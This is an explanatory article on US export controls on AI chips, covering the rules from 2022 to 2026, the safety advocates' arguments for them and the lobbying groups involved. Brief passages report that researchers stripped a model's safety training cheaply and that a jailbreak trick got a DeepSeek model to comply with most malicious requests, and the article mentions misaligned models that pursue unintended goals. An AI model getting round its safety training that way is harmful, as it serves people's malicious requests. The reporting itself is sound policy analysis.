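# AI safety advocates' campaigns for chip export controls and compute security

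## What are the AI chip export controls, and how have they changed since 2022?

AI chip export controls are US government rules that restrict sales of the most powerful AI processors to China and some other countries. The United States introduced them in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. AI safety advocates are among the groups that lobby for stricter rules. These organisations seek policies to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. They also campaign for compute security, which means protecting AI chips, data centres and the models stored in them from theft, diversion and unauthorised use. Their allies in Washington are often China hawks, who see China as a strategic adversary and favour strong measures to limit its power. Their main opponent is Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Critics,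 many of them within the AI safety community, argue that these campaigns feed a dangerous race between the United States and China.

### The chips and their makers

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations that AI needs. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers together. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work on these tables simultaneously, while an ordinary processor works through them a few entries at a time.

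A single chip is too slow to train a large AI model. Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used about 16,000 of them and finished in a few months. The usual word for this kind of computing power is "compute".

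The chips in such a cluster constantly exchange results, so the cluster's performance depends on the chips' raw speed, how fast data moves between them (interconnect bandwidth), and how fast each chip reads its own memory (memory bandwidth). US rules have used all three measures at different times.

Very few firms can supply these chips. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. It owns no chip factories, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its advanced processors. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. This concentration gives the US government its leverage, because rules that bind a few companies in friendly countries cover most of the world's supply.

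### How a control works

An export control is a legal rule that forbids selling certain goods abroad or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips.

BIS starts from a performance threshold. Its main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × length in bits of the numbers processed

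A chip can usually do twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length makes TPP comparable across number formats. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832.

A company that wants to sell a chip above the threshold to a controlled destination must apply for a licence. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", but weighs each one on its merits under "case-by-case" review. It can therefore open or close a market by changing the standard of review, without changing the threshold. The rules also cover chips that never enter the United States, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia, because BIS claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology.

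Enforcement is more limited than the rules might suggest. BIS has several hundred employees to oversee all the exports it regulates, and it relies heavily on sellers to check their own customers. This leaves room for diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to forbidden places or users. BIS can change its rules quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it issue a final rule without advance notice or public comment, which helps explain why the policy has changed so abruptly.

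### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed a licence requirement on chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100, then in wide use, met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. The same package restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to advanced Chinese factories. Nvidia responded within about a month with the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 GB/s, and later with the H800, a similar variant of the H100. Both were legal to sell in China.

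BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, and added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) to stop firms from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to firms with Chinese parent companies, wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the new rules' threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

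In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing terms for the whole world in three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would have stayed shut out. The remaining countries, some 120 of them, would have faced national caps. The default cap through 2027 was the computing power of about 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP) per country, though trusted companies had ways to obtain more. The rule also included the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

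Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this decision to protests from industry and US allies, and says that for the next year and a half it was uncertain which parts of the rule still applied. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

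### The H20 and the H200

By then the administration had reversed itself once on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence after all because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, and sales stopped. About three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

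On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump made a larger concession, announcing that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The fee took the form of an import tariff, possibly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips travelled from Asia through the United States, where the government collected the 25%, before going on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the arrangement infuriated China hawks. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff and the new export policy used the same performance thresholds.

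On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The makers' published specifications for the chips at issue compare as follows.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US policy on sales to China |
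|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence required since April 2025; sales allowed again from that summer |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The ceiling is just above the MI325X and well below Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and the B200 has more than twice the TPP of the H200. The chips differ much less in memory bandwidth, and the H20 has five-sixths as much as the H200. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, so the H20 is better for running models than one would expect from its TPP, though it is poor for training them.

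The January rule set conditions on chip exports to China. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any US order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US customers, and shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau press release, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

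By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having links to the Chinese military. But in July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

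Part of the reason was that China ran its own import licensing system. It didn't let the first H200s in until August, for ByteDance and Tencent, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for domestic chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

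In the quarter to late October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. These sales made up about 2% of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China and that its forecasts included no further sales, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported from Bloomberg.

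### Rented chips, and the position in December 2026

All of these rules covered the movement of hardware, so a Chinese company that could not import a Blackwell chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS first took this position long before anyone trained large AI models on rented machines.

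The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November 2026, sharply narrows that exemption. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, a small fraction of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work between them. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

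Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue, so the rule has had little effect on existing rentals so far. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that report their shipments are exempt from this requirement.

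For direct sales, the January policy still stands. A company may apply to sell China the H200, the MI325X or a weaker chip that meets the conditions, and BIS may approve the application. Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which Nvidia has begun to ship, remain off limits in practice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on the older chips were needed. Nvidia has now chosen not to use the permission it holds, but it could resume H200 shipments without a new decision from Congress.

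Safety advocates and China hawks mostly want to limit China's access to American compute, the advocates chiefly because they fear what advanced AI might do and the hawks because of military and economic rivalry. Chipmakers want to sell to China; Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding that market would be "a disservice to our country". The White House has tried to keep both a technological lead over China and a trade truce with it, and its departments have disagreed over how to balance the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. It appeared days after Bessent had criticized the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect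 of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that Trump said he understood "both sides of it". Several bills in Congress would give the executive branch less discretion over such decisions.

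## Why do people who fear advanced AI want to restrict chips?

Safety advocates worry about advanced AI wherever it is built, including in the United States, but export controls restrict only one input, chips, and only for some countries. To justify the controls on safety grounds, advocates have to show that governments can control compute more easily than any other input to AI, and that keeping it from China makes a catastrophe less likely. They give at least five arguments for the second claim. These arguments rest on different premises and sometimes conflict.

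### Why compute is easier to govern than the rest of AI

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, plus skilled people to combine them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rated these four inputs and the resulting trained model on four properties. The nineteen authors came from institutions including OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

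| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, based on four properties of compute. Large amounts of it are hard to hide, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published algorithm, by contrast, spreads easily, and the US government failed to contain the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has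 a good measure of research talent. The supply chain also depends on a handful of firms, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

These properties matter because developers need large amounts of compute. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew about 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on chips. Anyone who wants to train a leading model has to make a very large purchase from a few sellers.

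The idea predates the controls. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, raised the possibility of monitoring computing hardware to prevent misuse of AI, much as governments monitor fissile material. Three of them later helped to write the 2024 paper. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described data, algorithms and compute as the "AI triad". The same year his colleagues Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why leading AI work needs specialised chips, and why the United States and a few allies could restrict them.

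Chip controls would not prevent some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took less than a three-hundredth of the compute that Meta later used for Llama 3.1. A similarly small model could help someone design a pathogen. Researchers also removed the safety training from one of Meta's earlier models with a single chip and $200. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability every year. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any time will probably still need the most compute, so governments could still supervise the few organisations that train them.

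This alone does not justify export controls, because the same four properties would also let governments keep an international register of chips or require cloud companies to report their largest customers. The 2024 paper warned that export controls could increase geopolitical tension and encourage the targeted country to build its own chip industry, and its authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable.

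### A longer lead could leave time for safety work

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, is the best-known advocate of export controls on safety grounds. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the policy he recommends.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei disputed the suggestion that cheaper training had made the controls pointless. He argued that when a new method doubles efficiency, developers spend as much as before, or more, to build a better model, because better models are worth so much. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or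 2027. He wrote that if China could get those chips, there would be two AI superpowers, and if it could not, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while.

That essay is mostly about power. Amodei made the safety argument soon afterwards in an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast. He said that if the United States and China are level, each has every reason to keep pushing, and American politicians can reject any safety law by arguing that China would overtake. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. A country can extend its lead by going faster, but that leaves less time to be careful, a trade-off it avoids by slowing its rival. One law can also bind all the American companies, whereas nobody can impose a law on both the United States and China.

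A year later, in January 2026, Amodei repeated the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described the lead as a "buffer" that democracies can use to build AI more carefully. He called refusing to sell chips "perhaps the most important single action we can take", and said it would delay China by a few years at most.

How long a lead a chip shortage buys depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and gets no more, and that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *a* each year. The rival matches the leader's present model after *t* years, where

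*a*^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log *a*

Amodei guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would put a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips about 20 months behind. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The delay would be about 25 months at threefold but under 7 at sixtyfold, in which case a six-month pause for safety work would use up nearly all of the lead. The calculation is crude, because a rival would catch up sooner if it bought more chips and later if it could not copy the leader's methods. Still, it suggests that even a tenfold advantage in chips may not give the leader the two years in Amodei's example.

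The size of the chip advantage is also uncertain. Amodei thought that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to move a million, because it is hard to hide tens of billions of dollars of trade. BIS has since approved sales to China on nearly that scale, although Nvidia has now stopped shipping H200s there.

Even a long lead reduces risk only if somebody uses the time to work on safety. Export controls give American companies more time, but those companies also compete with one another, and the controls don't require them to slow down. Amodei recognises this. His plan combines export controls with a common legal framework for AI companies in democracies, and he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected both. Controls would weaken one argument against a safety law, that it would let China overtake, but they wouldn't remove what he names as the main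 obstacle, the trillions of dollars involved.

His essays are also in tension. In 2025 he hoped that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. But a country that pauses for six months gives up six months of that compounding, so a government that cared mainly about dominance would be tempted not to pause at all. This argument therefore works only if the US government wants to use its lead for safety and has the power to make companies comply.

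### Fewer developers might be easier to coordinate

Another argument for restricting chips applies, at least in principle, whichever country leads. Each additional organisation that can build dangerous AI might make a mistake or refuse to join an agreement. Sastry and colleagues note that coordinating on responsible uses could become harder if many states acquire large amounts of compute. Silicon Ranch defends export controls on this basis in *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to the researcher Zilan Qian, who thinks that Americans damage safety work with China by calling the controls "AI safety". Silicon Ranch accepts that people who agree on having fewer developers may still disagree about who "gets to hold the keys", and that Americans too readily assume that they should.

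This argument compares AI to nuclear weapons: it is good to stop more countries from getting them, even while cooperating with those countries on reactor safety. The comparison fits China badly, because non-proliferation rules mainly bind states that don't yet have the bomb, and China already has some of the world's leading AI developers. Controls that slow those developers without stopping them leave the number of parties to a future agreement unchanged. The argument is stronger for countries that have no leading developers yet. By that reasoning, the national caps in the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have done more for coordination than a ban on selling H200s to China.

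Wanting fewer people to hold the hardware is also a reason to rent chips out. Silicon Ranch argues that today's leading models are far from dangerous, and suggests that the United States could refuse to sell chips to Chinese companies but give them broad access through the cloud, with some monitoring. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley recommends offering small buyers remote access instead of hardware, so that chips stay in a few large data centres. Amodei told Schneider that rented chips worried him less than exported ones because the owner can cut off access at once, although he wanted large-scale rental to China to stop eventually. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals. People who support export controls only to limit who holds the hardware have little reason to support that rule.

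### Restriction could keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states

Safety advocates agree most fully with China hawks that an authoritarian government should not have the most powerful AI. Amodei fears that such AI would let a government run swarms of autonomous weapons, read all of its citizens' communications and pick out dissenters. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, because China combines strong AI companies, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. He compares selling China chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He says the aim of restricting chips is to prevent military dominance, and that he wants China to share in AI's scientific and medical benefits.

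This argument applies even if nobody pauses for safety, but it assumes that compute is the main thing standing between China and these capabilities. Whether that is true depends largely on how many copies of a model China would need to run. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage. A government that obtains published or stolen weights can therefore run a few copies without large numbers of exported chips. A few copies might be enough to design one pathogen. Amodei's main fear is of millions of copies working at once, which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Chip controls can limit AI on that scale even after the weights have leaked, but they offer much less protection against small-scale misuse.

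Some critics, including Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading with export controls. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* concedes that an American AI dystopia might be preferable to a Chinese one, but denies that these are the only options. Amodei partly agrees. He lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, among the actors that might abuse powerful AI, and asks for legal limits on both. Without such limits, the case for fearing Chinese dominance is no reason to be comfortable with American dominance.

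Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They wanted governments to treat advanced chips rather like fissile material, tracking each one and keeping them away from terrorists and rogue states. For the rivalry with China they relied more on deterrence. They expected that if one great power came close to dominating the world through AI, the others would sabotage its projects by launching cyberattacks or, if necessary, bombing data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

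"Superintelligence Strategy" supports compute security, but its argument is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope for a commanding American lead. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about how states behave, such a lead would give China a motive to attack before it became permanent. Amodei sees the danger in the two countries being evenly matched, when neither can risk slowing down. Which view is right depends on whether China could detect an approaching American breakthrough and sabotage it without unacceptable harm to itself, which nobody has tested.

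### Scarce chips could give the United States bargaining power

If China wants American chips and cannot get equally good ones elsewhere, the United States could offer them in return for safety commitments. Sastry and colleagues describe a more ambitious version in which a group of governments would buy most of the world's advanced chips and release them gradually. Countries would have a reason to join the group and follow its rules because it would be the main source of such chips. Sastry and colleagues also stress the scheme's drawbacks, including the enormous power it would give to whoever ran it.

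Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls are not a good bargaining tool and that restricting hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The recent history of the H200 also casts doubt on using controls to bargain. When the Trump administration allowed sales of the chip, it did not ask China to do anything about AI safety, and China's own import licensing kept the chips out for months anyway. An offer of chips has little value to a government that would rather build up domestic suppliers.

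Bargaining also conflicts with the reasons for a long lead. Every chip the United States trades away shortens that lead, and the United States cannot take hardware back after delivery. Rented compute would suit a bargain better, since the United States could withdraw it if China broke its promises, but China might not want to depend on compute that the United States could cut off. Amodei doubts that any deal could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a deal. The bargaining argument is the weakest of the five, and it would remain weak unless the United States decided to ask for safety commitments and China wanted the chips badly enough to give them.

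### Tracking chips now could keep a later agreement possible

Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to stop developing AI if they one day decided it had become too dangerous to continue. He describes an agreement that would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute. States would gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip from the factory, restrict research that makes training much more efficient, and verify each other's compliance. He thinks a deal between the United States and China could form the core of the agreement, with each bringing in its allies.

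Such an agreement becomes much harder if large numbers of chips go untracked. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they may leave no trace in financial or supply-chain records. Barnett wants stronger enforcement against smuggling, and chips that can confirm their location, which might later help to verify a treaty. He also wants controls on chipmaking equipment, because chips are easier to count when fewer factories make them. He argues that these steps would cost relatively little now, whereas widespread proliferation might be impossible to reverse. He would rather act early because nobody can say in advance how much proliferation is too much.

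This argument doesn't depend on trusting the current US government's intentions, because the government would only have to keep an option open for its successors. It does depend on China eventually cooperating. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust, though he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI.

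Barnett's argument directly supports tracking chips, but it supports refusing to sell them to China only on the further assumption that China would hide what it bought. A treaty inspector could monitor an H200 in a registered Chinese data centre more easily than one smuggled through shell companies, and a strict ban creates demand for smuggling. But Barnett also worries about chips that spread legally, since a country with a large stock of them may refuse to let inspectors in.

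A larger problem for the argument is that it depends on a concentrated supply chain, which controls might break up. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China strengthens its incentive to build a separate supply chain, whose chips foreign governments could not restrict or easily count. Amodei answers that China is determined to build one anyway, and that selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. If he is right, restrictions do little harm to the prospects for a future treaty, but they do more if American sales would slow Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers. Either way, algorithmic progress weakens the plan, because the agreed limit on training would have to keep falling. If an ordinary gaming card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, monitoring chips would probably become useless.

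### How much depends on when advanced AI arrives

Chip controls delay China but are unlikely to hold it back forever. In the interview with Schneider, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered, because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. The arguments for controls differ in how much they rely on such a forecast and on the US government's good intentions.

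| Argument | Does it need advanced AI to arrive soon? | Does it need a US government that would use its lead for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work | Yes, before China makes enough chips of its own | Yes |
| Fewer developers | Partly: new suppliers would eventually undo the effect | No, but the remaining developers must be willing to coordinate |
| Hostile states | Mostly, though a delay has some military value at any time | No, but the US must not abuse its own advantage |
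| Bargaining power | No, but the chips lose value as Chinese ones improve | It needs no lead, but the US must ask for safety in return |
| A later agreement | No, provided that chips remain countable | No, but both countries must want an agreement later |

Only the argument for keeping a later agreement possible holds without either condition, and it mainly supports tracking chips and keeping chipmaking concentrated. The arguments for denying chips to China depend much more on timing.

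Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) challenges the case for strict chip controls by questioning whether superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every mental task, is near. It draws on an article by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who wrote that much depends on whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. Brookings accepts that a blockade of a few years might be decisive if superintelligence were close and needed chips that only the United States had. But it judges that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. In that case, it argues, strict controls mainly give the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers. It adds that the Chinese company Zhipu has already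 built a strong coding model, GLM-5, entirely on domestic chips.

AI progress since February has contradicted the claim about a wall. Barnett, writing some months after Brookings, saw "no clear sign of slowing" in the growth of AI capabilities. Some contrary evidence predated the Brookings commentary. In January, Amodei had reported that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on the next generation of models. This feedback is why he expects a lead to be so valuable.

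The Brookings commentary relied on a plateau in AI progress that did not happen, so by its own test, the case for strict controls is now stronger than it appeared in February. Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is imminent, and Amodei grants that the trend may not continue and that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines. Defenders of the controls also still have to answer the commentary's points about lost sales and capable Chinese chips, which don't depend on the plateau.

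The belief that advanced AI is very close can also count against restricting chips, because a new policy may take effect too late. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with safety advocates, argues that policies on where chips are made will come too late if advanced AI is very close. If it is distant, the essay argues, countries will win by getting more benefit from AI. An addendum written after discussion with readers accepts that export controls, unlike production policy, probably do matter. Export controls can act faster because they cut off the next shipment, while a new factory takes years to build.

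Amodei says that he would refuse to sell chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away, because China will pursue its own industry regardless and American chips would only help it in the meantime. His position therefore depends less on timing than Brookings assumes, and rests instead on the claim that American sales do little to hold back Chinese chipmakers. Anyone unsure about both the timing and that claim also has to consider which mistake would be easier to correct. BIS can tighten its rules in a day, but it cannot recall chips already running in Chinese data centres. Nor could the United States easily win back Chinese customers who had spent years moving to domestic chips.

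## Who runs these campaigns, and why do they work with China hawks?

Lobbying groups, think tanks and one leading AI company, Anthropic, do most of the safety movement's campaigning on chips, though only some of them call themselves safety organisations. In 2026 they campaigned mainly for three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily bar sales of the most powerful chips to China and let Congress block other sales. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where their chips are. The MATCH Act aims to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. China hawks support the same bills, mostly for different reasons.

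### Lobbying groups and think tanks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington lobbying group whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. It campaigns for rules on the most powerful models but presents itself as a public-interest group rather than a safety organisation. ARI has endorsed all three bills. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* reports that Carson said the bills would protect American leadership in AI from competitors such as China. He did not mention catastrophic risks.

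The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In May 2023 the Center organised a statement in which leading researchers and company heads warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Action Fund has endorsed the Chip Security Act. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 while still at school, also campaigns for safety laws. Both groups sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Adam Billen, Encode's head of public policy, told TechCrunch in October 2025 that an industry that cared about beating China would push for export controls.

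Congress relies on think tanks for much of its technical analysis of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studies how to manage the risks of advanced AI and published an early proposal for verifying chips' locations in 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants faster scientific and economic growth and does not call itself a safety organisation. It argued against selling the H200 to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defence think tank. Its spokeswoman told Politico, for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), that it takes no institutional positions on policy, but it publishes people who do. Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of IFP wrote its June 2025 plan for stopping chip smuggling.

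The Future of Life Institute is best known for asking AI developers, in an open letter of March 2023, to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, has proposed legal caps on the compute that anyone may use for AI, with security features in the chips to help enforce them. These caps would bind American companies too, so his proposal goes well beyond export controls.

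### Anthropic

Anthropic calls itself a safety company and sells some of the world's most capable AI models. In January 2025 Amodei argued for stricter chip controls in a Wall Street Journal article written with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. That December Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued for them before a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He asked the administration not to allow sales of chips like the H200. Six days later Trump announced that he would allow such sales.

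Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 paper, gives the company's fullest case for extending the American lead. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its controls, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese developers stay only a few months behind by using smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

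Most of the paper concerns military power, repression and markets. It also repeats Amodei's argument that a close race discourages caution, and adds that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round its safety training, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence of weak safeguards against misuse, but they show little about whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their AI.

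Anthropic also argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. The history of nuclear weapons gives this argument little support. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic arms in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer to equal.

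In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, Amodei ranked his reasons for wanting controls. His "primary concern" was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. His "secondary concern" covered cyberattacks, biological attacks and seriously misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. He opposed US sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China because he thought China could not overtake the United States without American chips. He also asked for action against smuggling and large-scale distillation, and for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models.

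That autumn he called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that leading developers let in outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the last step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

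Strict controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of Amodei's plan, points out that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has said that protecting American AI companies from competition was never his goal, though he was talking about a proposed ban, which he opposes, on Chinese open-weights models (models that anyone can download).

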